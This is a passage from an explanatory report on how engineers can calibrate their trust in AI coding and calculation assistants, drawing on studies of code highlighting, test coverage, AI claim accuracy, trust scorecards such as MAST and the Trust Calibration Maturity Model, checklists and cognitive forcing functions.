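| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens kept | – | 74% | 35% |

Marking low-probability tokens brought no benefit. Programmers were significantly faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on low-probability tokens. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit also makes the results harder to interpret, since 70% of attempts ran out of time with no highlights or with low-probability marks, compared with 44% with marks on likely edits.

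The marks changed what people edited. Programmers kept 53.5% of the tokens that the better method would have marked when they had no highlighting, and 35.3% when they had it. One programmer ignored the low-probability marks because there were too many of them. Others complained that even the better marks gave no hint of what was wrong.

The likely-edit method had a large advantage that a real tool would lack, because other programmers had, in effect, already found most of the errors. The researchers had nine programmers correct programs from the same set, six for each program, and marked the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. The experiment shows that good marks probably help, but a tool would have to predict them for code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on records of how programmers edit AI-written code.

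### Passing tests

Passing tests are good evidence only about the behaviour they cover. One of the three programs converted numbers to base 7. Deleting a single marked "0" was enough to pass every test, but the program still failed on a case the tests didn't cover. Eight of the 30 programmers submitted it with this fault: three of the nine who had likely-edit marks, three of the ten who had low-probability marks and two of the 11 who had none. These groups are too small to show whether the marks made the mistake more common.

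How much an engineer can learn from a passing test depends on how often wrong code would fail it. Suppose the assistant writes 200 code changes, 130 correct and 70 wrong, and every correct change passes. If the tests also let through 21 of the wrong changes, 86% of the changes that pass are correct. If they let through 49, only 73% are, which is not much better than the 65% that were correct before testing.

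Tests that the assistant writes for its own code could easily be of the weaker kind. If it misreads the hoist's maximum lowering speed as 0.5 m/s instead of 0.3, it may write a speed limiter and a test that both use 0.5, and the test will pass despite the mistake. Ruth could avoid this by writing the expected speed into the test herself, from the requirement that Tomas has already checked.

AI-written tests can catch real errors. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) analyses the development of a 21,000-line Python program in which Claude wrote all the code and tests. The tests revealed errors in 15 (14.3%) of the 105 pieces of work with the necessary records. Eight of these errors were in the new tests themselves and four were in the program's logic. In the other three cases, Claude had made a correct change but hadn't updated the existing tests to match. The counts exclude any errors the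 tests missed. Since the tests were often at fault, an engineer should consider that a failing test may be wrong before letting the assistant change the code.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) examines 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of people who write code for research, most of them at US universities. Each person described one task and how they had judged the AI's output. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Some probably did more than they wrote down, but the figures suggest that many rely mainly on whether the code runs and the output looks reasonable.

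Running the code is a useful check for crashes but a poor one for wrong formulas. A script that divides by eight instead of four will run without an error, and a scientist exploring new data may not notice the wrong result because she doesn't know in advance what it should be.

O'Brien and colleagues also found no reliable link between the checks people reported and their confidence in their own evaluation. That confidence was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone. A manager who asks Ruth how sure she is that a change works may therefore learn more about her general confidence than about her checks. He would do better to ask which tests she ran and what they covered.

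### The type of claim

Besides writing code, an assistant makes many claims, and some types are wrong more often than others. Leith also checked about 3,900 statements Claude made to the user during the same project, including factual reports, explanations of how code worked, diagnoses of faults and proposed design fixes. Two AI models from competing companies scored each statement against the code and the project's records, with similar results. The table gives one model's scores.

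| Type of claim | Scored as accurate |
|---|---|
| Reported or verified fact | 94.3% |
| Explanation of how existing code works | 91.1% |
| Diagnosis of a fault's cause | 89.3% |
| Proposed design fix | 79.4% |

The figure for design fixes is misleadingly low because it counts every proposal the user didn't adopt as inaccurate. A user may reject a sound proposal because it is too much work or brings too little benefit. Without those proposals, accuracy rises to 93.4%, about the same as for facts. That figure could be too high, since some of the rejected proposals may also have been faulty.

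The difference between facts and diagnoses is more convincing. About 6% of factual statements were wrong, compared with 11% of diagnoses. In one case, the user couldn't find a file, and Claude blamed a boundary between its working environment and the user's. It then failed to find the file from its own environment. Ruth could test a diagnosis like this before acting on it by working out what else would be true if it were correct. If the file were on the assistant's side of a boundary, the assistant could open it.

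Factual statements need checking too when a lot depends on them. Claude reported that the program called certain functions millions of times, half a minute after counting fewer than 300,000 calls to each. A person checked 400 of the AI scores and agreed with at least 93% of them for every type of claim, so the scoring seems sound. But all the statements came from one project and one family of models, and the ranking might differ for beam calculations or controller code.

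Small error rates add up over a long response. If each factual statement has a 94.3% chance of being right and errors are independent, a response with four of them has about a 21% chance of containing at least one error. Leith found that between a fifth and a quarter of responses contained at least one, not counting proposed fixes. If Ruth acts on only one statement in a long answer, she should check that statement, because the accuracy of the others is weak evidence that it is right.

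## Scoring an AI system before engineers adopt it

Before relying on an assistant for a type of work, a team can gather evidence on how well the assistant does it and record that evidence in a system scorecard. The hoist team would want to know whether anyone has tested the assistant on beam calculations, how often it got them wrong and whether the errors followed a pattern. Ines could then decide which calculations to give it and how closely to check them, without judging each answer by its wording or layout.

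### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), from Virginia Tech and the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories in the US, proposes a scorecard that rates an AI system on five dimensions, each at one of four levels. Level 1 means nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps users calibrate their trust. Levels 2, 3 and 4 mean basic, systematic and comprehensive work. The researchers regard level 4 as an aspiration for most systems, so the table summarizes the requirements for levels 2 and 3.

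| Dimension | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Known performance on a similar task | Systematic tests on the task itself, with an estimate of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Main sources of bias identified, and at least one kind of bias and one of robustness measured | Several kinds measured on the task, and users told when to use the system |
| Transparency | Users have a rough idea of how the system produced an output, and someone has probed its workings informally | Users have a roughly correct idea, and someone has studied its workings systematically |
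| Safety and security | Some protection, which users can't verify | Tested protection, confidential inputs and outputs, and known training data |
| Usability | A working interface with training or documentation | Usability tests, comprehensive documentation and attention to user feedback |

Bias here means systematic error that makes a system do worse on some inputs than on others. Robustness is how stable its performance is when inputs or conditions change.

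Scoring begins with a particular user and task, because a student and a weapons analyst need different things from the same system. An expert who knows the system then scores each dimension separately. To reach a level on a dimension, the system must meet every requirement of that level, but the expert can still note any requirements it meets at higher levels.

In their first example, Steinmetz and colleagues score ChatGPT with GPT-4. The user is an analyst who judges whether reports are consistent with agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the task is to answer questions about nuclear science.

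| Dimension | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 2 | Results on general science questions, but not on nuclear science |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | Some published research, but not on this task |
| Transparency | 1 | No access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) |
| Safety and security | 2 | Good guardrails, but users can't verify them and must send their questions to OpenAI |
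| Usability | 3 | Intuitive interface, useful documentation, customization and user feedback |

GPT-4 was among the leading models when the researchers scored it, yet it reached level 3 only for usability. Even that score looks generous, because level 3 requires established usability testing and the researchers don't mention any in their example.

The score for performance characterization was low because the researchers had too little evidence to know how well GPT-4 answered nuclear questions. They found only one public set of nuclear science questions, with 100 items. If a model answered 80 of those correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%, which is a wide range for an analyst deciding how much of the model's output to check.

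A poor system can therefore score higher than a good one on this dimension. An assistant that gets 40% of beam stresses wrong would score high if a team had carefully measured that error rate, while a better assistant that nobody had tested on beams would score 1 or 2. Steinmetz and colleagues say that they are rating knowledge of performance, and they intend the scorecard to accompany the performance figures. A manager who sees only the levels could easily misread them.

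Their second example shows why adding up the levels would also be a mistake. The PhaseNet model finds the arrival times of earthquake waves in recordings from ground sensors. The version they scored reached level 3 for performance characterization because tests on Italian data showed that it finds about 80% of arrivals, give or take five percentage points. It scored 2 for transparency and 1 for everything else, partly because using it requires programming skills. The five levels add up to 8 for PhaseNet and 10 for GPT-4, although a seismologist has much better evidence about when to trust PhaseNet than the analyst has about GPT-4.

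Steinmetz and colleagues say they have found the model very useful in conversations about trust, but they report no trial with users and don't test whether people who see a completed scorecard accept fewer wrong outputs or reject fewer correct ones. They acknowledge that some criteria are subjective but don't report whether two experts would give the same system the same levels.

### Scoring the hoist team's assistant

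The following scores are illustrative, and all the facts behind them are invented. The assistant is a commercial chat tool of the kind available in 2026, which runs on the vendor's computers. The user, Ines, asks it to calculate the bending stress in a steel beam from a written description.

The team has recorded 200 such calculations, and Ines checked each one by hand. The assistant got 190 right, or 95%, with a confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. Eight of the ten errors were among the 40 beams with a central load, and the other two were among the remaining 160.

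| Dimension | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | 3 | The team has tested the task itself and estimated the uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | 1 | The team has compared load types but has never measured robustness |
| Transparency | 1 | The vendor keeps the model's weights private |
| Safety and security | 2 | The vendor describes its protections, but the team can't verify them |
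| Usability | 2 | The tool has good documentation, but the team knows of no usability tests |

The team could probably raise the second score in an afternoon by describing 30 of the beams in different words or units and counting how often the answers change. This test would be worth doing regardless of its effect on the score, because Tomas and Ines may well describe the same beam differently.

Raising the transparency score might not help Ines. If the team switched to a model with public weights, the team could examine how it works and perhaps reach level 2, but the new model might get more stresses wrong.

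Ines would learn the most from the pattern of errors, which the levels don't show. If a hand check takes five minutes and an accepted error wastes two hours, she should check only the beams with a central load, because skipping the check wastes an average of 24 minutes per beam on those and 1.5 minutes on the others. The team should therefore keep the error counts next to the levels.

The scores cover only this task. Ruth would need a separate scorecard for code changes, and the team would have to repeat its tests after a model update. Until then, the old results would describe performance on a similar system, so level 3 would no longer be justified.

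### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) takes the nine standards that a 2015 directive sets for reports by US intelligence analysts and applies them to AI systems. The scorecard, known as MAST, originally had a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) for each criterion. Later studies of MAST with users changed the scale to 1 to 4. The examples in the last column are invented.

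| Criterion | Question for the rater | What a good assistant might do for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Does the system identify its sources and methods? | Name the formula and where it comes from |
| Uncertainty | Does it explain how uncertain a result is? | Warn that a sketch leaves the supports unclear |
| Distinguishing | Does it separate results from the data behind them? | List her inputs apart from its own assumptions |
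| Analysis of alternatives | Does it assess other plausible results? | Give the stress for both a central and a spread load |
| Customer relevance | Does it give users useful information? | Compare the stress with the 120 MPa limit |
| Logic | Can users see how it reached the result? | Show each step |
| Change | Does it explain differences from earlier results? | Point out that an earlier version gave 142 MPa |
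| Accuracy | Are its judgments as accurate as the information allows? | Calculate the right stress |
| Visualization | Does it use helpful images? | Draw the beam with its load and supports |

Blasch and colleagues illustrated the scorecard with three existing intelligence tools. One of them matches chat messages about a location with objects in surveillance video. It scored 3 for accuracy but 0 for analysis of alternatives, because it offers only one interpretation of what it finds. They considered the 0 acceptable because the tool's users work in real time and can rarely stop to weigh options. They let users decide which ratings a job needs.

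Blasch and his co-authors based these ratings, which were notional, on earlier reports about the tools. They gave accuracy a 3 because users can verify the results visually, but they gave no error rate. Easy verification is valuable, but a tool that is easy to verify can still be wrong often. They nevertheless suggest that a new user could reasonably trust a tool if most of its ratings were high and certified.

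### What happened when experts used high-MAST systems

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested MAST with security professionals. They built two systems, each in two versions. The high-MAST version had extra features meant to earn good ratings, while the low-MAST version had only what people needed to do the task. Participants used one version, then rated it on MAST's nine criteria and several questionnaires, including the 12-item trust scale by Jian and her co-authors.

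The first system, Facewise, compared a photo from an identity document with a photo of a traveller. The researchers recruited officers at three US airports and analysed the results of 146 of them, 73 for each version. The officers judged 80 pairs of photos, giving an initial judgment of each pair before seeing whether Facewise classed it as a match. High-MAST Facewise also showed its confidence, warned about expired documents and had a page about its training data and reasoning.

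The second system, READIT, grouped and summarized news reports. Twenty-three analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security used it to look for a terrorist threat in a fictional city and wrote a 250-word report. Two researchers graded the analysts' reports from 1 to 5.

| | High-MAST | Low-MAST | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers: MAST total (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | < .001 |
| Officers: trust (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.18 | .023 |
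| Officers: share of correct decisions | 0.77 | 0.75 | .097 |
| Officers: average response time | 13.3 s | 11.3 s | .010 |
| Analysts: MAST total (9 to 36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | .002 |
| Analysts: trust (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.42 | .119 |
| Analysts: report quality (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.33 | .505 |

The extra features raised MAST ratings in both experiments and raised the officers' trust on the Jian scale. A second trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between the two groups of officers (4.26 versus 4.00), so the evidence for higher trust is modest.

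The officers with high-MAST Facewise took about two seconds longer per response and got two percentage points more of their decisions right. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from just below zero to a little over four points, so the features may have helped slightly or made no difference. The analysts' results are much less certain because only 11 people used one version of READIT and 12 the other. The same rough calculation gives an interval from about two grades worse to about one grade better for reports written with the high-MAST version.

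The higher trust in Facewise was not clearly an improvement. The algorithm was 95% accurate on test data during its development, but only about 56% accurate on the difficult photos, many of which showed siblings. Guessing would be right about half the time. At least 40 of the 80 pairs were difficult, so an officer who trusted Facewise more might have done better on the easy pairs and worse on the hard ones. The main results don't show how often officers switched from a correct first judgment to a wrong answer from the algorithm, which would help to settle this.

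### What the MAST ratings measured

Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, but the officers rated the accuracy of the high-MAST version at 2.82 out of 4 and the other version at 2.42. The gap in the analysts' ratings for READIT was even larger, 3.18 against 1.92, although the high-MAST group wrote no better reports. So when users fill in MAST, even the accuracy rating can rise without the system being right more often.

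The rating form may have contributed to this. Each question came with a description of the relevant features in the version the participant had used. Under accuracy, for example, participants who had used low-MAST Facewise read that it gave no confidence score and no information about its performance. After reading this, they would probably give a low rating whatever they had noticed while using the system.

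Some of the features also overlapped. Facewise calculated a confidence score for each pair of photos, and the researchers counted it towards both uncertainty and accuracy. For the analysis of alternatives, they added the probabilities that the faces were similar or dissimilar, which came directly from the same score. So the confidence score could raise three of the nine ratings, and if it was unreliable for siblings, all three ratings would be misleading for siblings too.

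Salehi and colleagues found that people who gave a system high MAST ratings also tended to trust it, consider it beneficial and see less risk in using it. Among the officers, MAST totals accounted for 31% of the variation in trust on the Jian scale. The researchers take this as support for MAST, but each participant gave all their ratings at the end of the same session. Someone who liked Facewise could easily have rated it highly on every form. Used this way, MAST works much like a trust questionnaire and reflects the officers' impressions more than the algorithm itself.

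The researchers used MAST both to design the systems and to evaluate them. They anticipated objections to this and replied that the participants had no part in the design. This means designers weren't rating their own work, but it doesn't establish whether the features were worth having. The study mainly shows that people notice features built to satisfy MAST.

Salehi and colleagues did not test whether trust matched performance, and they call the link between MAST and appropriate trust an open question. No one in the experiments used a completed scorecard to decide when to rely on a system, so the results can't show whether Ines would make better decisions with a MAST scorecard for her assistant.

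To find out whether trust was too high or too low, the researchers would have needed to put trust and performance on the same scale. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that does this while a person is using an AI system. It subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, M, from an estimate of the person's trust, H:

Δ = H − M

If the difference is larger than a chosen threshold, the testbed shows a warning and sends the language model a prompt. Ines expects 80% of every kind of output to be correct, so with a threshold of 10 percentage points she would get warnings about both her beam calculations (−15 points) and her code changes (+15 points). The method depends on a good estimate of M, which the researchers lacked for the analysts' task because READIT gave no direct answers that they could simply mark as right or wrong.

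### The case for MAST as a design aid

*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by many of the same researchers, makes a different case for MAST. It argues that principles such as transparency are too abstract for developers to know what to build, while professional standards are more specific, and the people who will use the system already know and accept them.

In Cohen and colleagues' method, a design team first decides what the system should do and what rating it should reach on each criterion. The team then proposes features, records which criteria each one serves, and asks prospective users to rate mock-ups and later working prototypes. If the ratings or the performance fall short, the team revises the design. Cohen and colleagues also encourage teams to measure users' decisions, including how often they follow the system's recommendations.

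The history of READIT supports this advice. The first design was for monitoring social media. Before anyone could use the system, 43 people recruited online watched a demonstration of mock-ups and rated them. The high-MAST mock-up scored significantly higher on eight of the nine criteria and met its targets. The researchers still abandoned the design, partly because they had no suitable data to make it work and feedback suggested that it would not make a credible prototype for real analysts.

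Analysts using the high-MAST version of the second design, with its extra features, also took an average of ten minutes longer to finish the whole task, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. A team that adds a feature for every criterion may give its users a screen full of information to read.

MAST still seems useful for finding missing features. If the hoist team had gone through the criteria before choosing an assistant, it might have asked for one that lists its assumptions separately. A separate list would have made the mistake behind the 71 MPa figure easy to spot. The team would still have had to test whether the assistant stated its assumptions correctly and whether engineers read them.

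### MITRE's question list

A team can also ask what has made people gain or lose trust in earlier AI systems. In *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) collected 67 incidents in which this happened for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Eight came from their own interviews with people in defence, intelligence, aviation and healthcare, 29 from earlier publications and 30 from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. They turned the incidents into 101 items and merged the overlapping ones, which left 53.

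The items fall into eight areas, from user requirements to maintenance after release. Each has a few open questions and at least one example, and there are no scores. Developers, users and others affected by the system meet for 30 to 60 minutes in each development cycle, answer some of the questions and agree on how to tell when they have dealt with each issue.

Several questions in MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024) would suit the hoist team. One is what other sources users could consult to confirm an output. The example is an intelligence user who checked a threat that an AI had identified with another group of analysts. Ines could check the assistant's output with a hand calculation, provided the assistant shows the load and supports it used.

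Another question is what raw data people need to judge an output. In that example, developers removed the raw data from a display when they introduced an AI. Users protested because they relied on small cues in the data to notice what the AI missed, and the developers put the data back. A team that replaced Ines's load diagrams with the assistant's summaries could make the same mistake.

Another question on the list is how users will learn of updates and understand their effects. The hoist team could ask the vendor this before buying the assistant, so that the team knows when to repeat its tests. The team could not answer some of the other questions itself, such as who labelled the training data and what skills the labellers had.

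The incidents are about gains and losses of trust, so the list also covers things that affect trust for poor reasons. One user quoted under usability said that an AI would "just need to look pretty sleek, user friendly, organized" to earn more trust. A clean interface can prevent mistakes, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. A team that acted only on that comment could turn under-trust into over-trust. A separate item covers how users might become too confident or not confident enough, so the team should consider it together with usability.

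Dorton and Stanley acknowledge that developers could dismiss questions as irrelevant or give superficial answers just to complete the list. The list also doesn't tell developers what to do when they find a problem. Dorton and Stanley agreed on the items through discussion, without testing whether others would draw the same lessons from the incidents. They say more research is needed on how to use the list. They argue that the large overlap between the original items suggests they have found most of the important issues. The overlap is weak evidence that the list covers most of the issues important to engineers, because most of the interviews came from defence, intelligence and aviation, and the database records only harm.

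### Older scales for engineering simulations

Engineers had to decide how far to trust computer simulations long before they had AI assistants. A simulation of a hoist's frame can produce a precise, colourful picture of the stresses and still be wrong, and the manager who has to approve the frame may not be able to tell. Two scales from the 2000s rate how far a simulation can be trusted.

Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model at Sandia in 2007. It rates a simulation from 0 to 3 on six elements: how faithfully it represents the geometry, how faithfully it represents the physics, whether the code is correct, how large the numerical errors are, how the results compare with experiments, and how thoroughly the analysts have studied uncertainty. Like Steinmetz and colleagues' model, it rates how complete the evidence is, so a simulation can score high and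 still be too inaccurate for a given job.

NASA issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The original version rates eight factors from 0 to 4, including the quality of the input data, the robustness of the results, the simulation's history of use and the qualifications of the people who run it. The top level for validation requires the results to agree with real-world data, so this rating depends on both whether someone has tested the simulation and whether it is right.

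| Instrument | Form | Evidence about correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Calibration Maturity Model | Levels 1 to 4 on five dimensions | Tests on the user's task for level 3 |
| MAST | Ratings from 1 to 4 on nine criteria | A rater's judgment |
| ELATE | Written answers to 53 items | Whatever the team decides to collect |
| Predictive Capability Maturity Model | Levels 0 to 3 on six elements | Comparisons with experiments relevant to the application |
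| NASA-STD-7009 (2008) | Levels 0 to 4 on eight factors | Agreement with real-world data for the top validation level |

The simulation scales require more specific evidence than MAST or ELATE. The team could validate a simulation of the frame by loading a real frame, measuring the strain at several points and comparing the measurements with the simulation's results. The closest equivalent for an assistant is to test it on problems with known answers, such as the team's 200 beams, but a MAST rating for accuracy doesn't require either kind of test.

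The older scales don't transfer completely to assistants, because simulations are more predictable. In a conventional beam program, making the beam 1% longer raises the bending stress from a central load by 1%, so the team can learn something about a 3.1 m beam from tests on a 3 m beam. After a small change in wording, an assistant might treat the same central load as evenly spread and halve the stress. It may also answer the same request differently on another day. The team would need more test cases, in the words its engineers use, and would have to repeat some of them.

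An AI scorecard could usefully consider the people who use the system, as NASA considers the people who run a simulation. An engineer who knows how a central load bends a beam can catch errors that a new colleague would accept, so the same assistant may suit one and not the other. Steinmetz and colleagues require measuring how well people do the job with the system, but only at level 4. Well before that level, the hoist team could record who checked the assistant's results and how many of its errors each person caught.

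The team could also avoid part of the problem by having the assistant prepare the input for a beam program it has already validated. The program would do the calculation, so the evidence for its accuracy would still apply. Ines would then have to check the load, supports and dimensions the assistant entered against her drawing.

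## Checking each output with checklists and forced pauses

Even when the hoist team knows that its assistant gets 95% of beam stresses right, Ines still has to decide what to do with each one. An output checklist gives her a fixed set of checks to complete before she uses a stress value. A cognitive forcing function makes her think about the problem before she can accept the assistant's answer, for example by having her write down her own estimate. Either could change what she does with a single output, regardless of what she thinks of the assistant in general.

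### How a checklist works and how it fails

With a checklist for beam calculations, Ines might check where the load sits on the drawing, which formula the assistant used, whether the units agree and what stress a rough hand estimate gives. The first two checks would have exposed the error behind the 71 MPa figure, because the assistant's formula didn't fit the load on the drawing. Ines already knows the right formula, but the checklist makes her compare the assistant's formula with the drawing even when she is thinking about the gearbox.

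A checklist directs an engineer's attention, which can make her miss errors that aren't on the list. Suppose an engineer, Ines, finds 40% of an assistant's errors when she reads its work without a checklist. With one, she finds 90% of the errors it covers but only 10% of the others, because she stops looking once she has answered the last question.

| | Errors the list covers | Other errors | Found without the list | Found with the list |
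|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a model update | 80 | 20 | 40 | 74 |
| After a model update | 30 | 70 | 40 | 34 |

With these detection rates, the list helps only if it covers more than 37.5% of the errors. After the update, the list does more harm than good. Ines would have trouble noticing, because she still finds nine in ten of the errors she looks for.

More questions would cover more errors but take more time. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) describes a similar dispute over cockpit checklists. From a systems engineering point of view, a list that verifies the aircraft's configuration should include every item, but from a human performance point of view, it should suit people's abilities and limits. For Ines, 20 questions at 30 seconds each would take ten minutes, twice as long as working out the stress by hand, so she would do better to recalculate instead.

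A checklist also replaces a vague judgment with questions that have definite answers. Ines may go by a calculation's tidy layout if she asks herself whether it looks right, but she has to look at the drawing to answer a checklist question about where the load sits.

Checklist questions need precise wording. When O'Brien and colleagues analysed how researchers check AI-written code, they often found statements such as "I tested the suggestion", which they counted as simply running the code unless the writer mentioned a test suite, such as a set of unit tests. A box marked "Tested" would be just as ambiguous, since Ruth could honestly tick it after running the program once. The question "Which test fails without this change and passes with it?" would be harder to misread.

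Answering even a precise question can become a habit. After 50 calculations with the right units, Ines may tick the units box without looking. In the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants missed most of the errors that broke rules shown on the screen. A checklist might have done better, because participants didn't have to apply the rules one by one, but the experiment shows that people can overlook a rule even when it is displayed.

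The list can make careless ticking harder by requiring evidence. Ines might have to write down the load's position and her own estimate of about 140 MPa next to the assistant's 71 MPa. She could hardly overlook the mismatch, and a colleague could later see what she had compared.

A completed form can still reassure people more than it should. If Tomas reviews the beam design and sees four answers filled in, he may not look at the drawing himself. But Ines may have copied the load's position from the assistant's text, and then the form would repeat any mistake the assistant made. The evidence is useful only if it comes from a source other than the assistant's output and somebody looks at it.

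The checklist should include a rough estimate of the result, even when the method looks sound. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which Gu and others watched 22 professional analysts check AI-generated data analyses. The analysts started with what the AI had done and considered whether the data made sense only after something looked off. In the beam calculation, every step is correct for a spread load, so nothing looks off.

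### Surgical checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item list from the World Health Organization (WHO), meant to improve communication in the surgical team and make care more consistent. According to *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), the share of patients who died fell by almost half.

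Hospitals around the world soon adopted such lists. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards.

| | Eight hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
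|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ranges from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The checklists may therefore have had a modest benefit, but an effect as large as in the first study is very unlikely. Of 17 specific complications, one became significantly less common and two became more common.

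Patients in Ontario faced less risk to begin with, partly because about 60% of them had outpatient procedures, but this can't fully explain the difference between the studies. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the risk of death was similar to that in the first study but didn't fall significantly, going from 1.71% before the checklist was introduced to 1.58% afterwards.

Surgical teams may have completed the checklist without doing the checks properly. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, a trade-press article on the study, disputes such figures in its headline. Even accurate figures wouldn't show how carefully teams did the checks.

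Urbach and colleagues suggest that teams may use a checklist less well when it is mandatory. They also note that the only studies with results close to the original study's had combined the checklist with team training or a wider safety programme. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than the rest.

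The first study may also have overestimated the benefit because it had no comparison group. Other improvements at the eight hospitals could account for part of the fall in deaths. The Ontario study has the same weakness, but it covered far more hospitals, so a change at any one of them would affect the result less.

Later results were mixed too. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies of the WHO checklist, including one by Tillman and others of 6,935 US cases. In that study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the overall infection rate and the death rate hardly changed. The researchers looked at seven types of surgery, so one large fall could be due to chance.

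Surgery is only a rough guide to checking AI output, because the WHO list helps team members talk to each other and carry out known steps, whereas Ines has to judge whether a calculation is right, often alone and perhaps 20 times a day. The Ontario study is more useful as a warning about measurement, since a manager who sees that the hoist team has completed 99% of its checklists still doesn't know whether the team is catching more errors.

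### Cockpit checklists

After investigators cited improper checklist use as a factor in several accidents, aviation engineers built electronic checklists that keep track of skipped items so that none is missed. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports on a simulation involving an engine shutdown and warns that such systems may solve some problems but create others.

An electronic list for the hoist team could easily have this effect. It would show Ines whether she had skipped the load question, but not whether she had looked at the drawing before answering it. If the software also answered some questions for her, she would be relying on a second automated aid to check the first.

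Developers of checklists may also misjudge when and how people will use them. Burian found, in *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, that many of the developers' expectations did not match what happens in an emergency. The paper drew on interviews with pilots who had been in incidents and accidents, observations of crews in simulators, and an analysis of paper and electronic lists. The hoist team's manager might expect Ruth to go through her list before she accepts a code change, but on a Friday afternoon with a release due, she may accept the change first and fill in the list afterwards.

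### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is harder to complete afterwards than a checklist, because the software withholds the answer or the "accept" button until the user has done something. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others that tested three versions, in which people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait before seeing it, or choose whether to see it. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best. A team that chooses the forcing function its engineers like most could therefore end up with the least effective one.

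Deciding first is practical for a beam stress, which Ines can estimate in two minutes, but not for a large code change, because Ruth would have to write much of the code herself. Many assistants show a plan before or alongside a long piece of work, and she could examine the plan instead.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions with 214 people recruited online in the UK and the US. Participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising council minutes. Three of the five plans had one planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps), which the drafts repeated. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed the procedure assigned to their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

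One group chose a step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in it. Another named the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. The researchers counted feedback as over-reliance if the participant accepted work that contained a planted error.

People who questioned the AI's assumptions had the lowest over-reliance rate, and those who answered the "what if" questions had the highest. This was the only significant difference between any two groups. It suggests that one prompt works better than the other, but the experiment does not show whether either works better than no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues go beyond this result when they conclude that questioning assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively.

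A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group without a prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45), which would mean the prompt made people less accurate. But the accuracy of all four groups is in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and accuracy is higher on the tasks with errors, where raw accuracy was lower. The researchers may have coded accurate feedback as inaccurate in this analysis, in which case the adjusted figures would favour the assumptions prompt. The paper describes the two orders as consistent with each other, so a reader can't tell which is right.

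Questioning assumptions did not seem to burden people much. Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the four groups, and people found the assumptions prompt less demanding than the two prompts together. They considered the combination the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so their preferences were a poor guide to what worked, as in the 2021 experiment.

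The researchers also interviewed 12 other people while they tried the prompts. One had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led this person back to a step in the plan where the AI seemed to have assumed it had information that the source document didn't contain. Similarly, Ines could find the error in her beam by asking what the assistant had assumed about the load.

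Ines would do better to work this out from the drawing than to choose from a list the assistant provides. In the experiment, the AI model that wrote the plans also wrote the possible assumptions in advance, though participants could enter their own. If such a list left out how the load is distributed, she could answer the prompt and still accept 71 MPa.

### Short critiques and a null result

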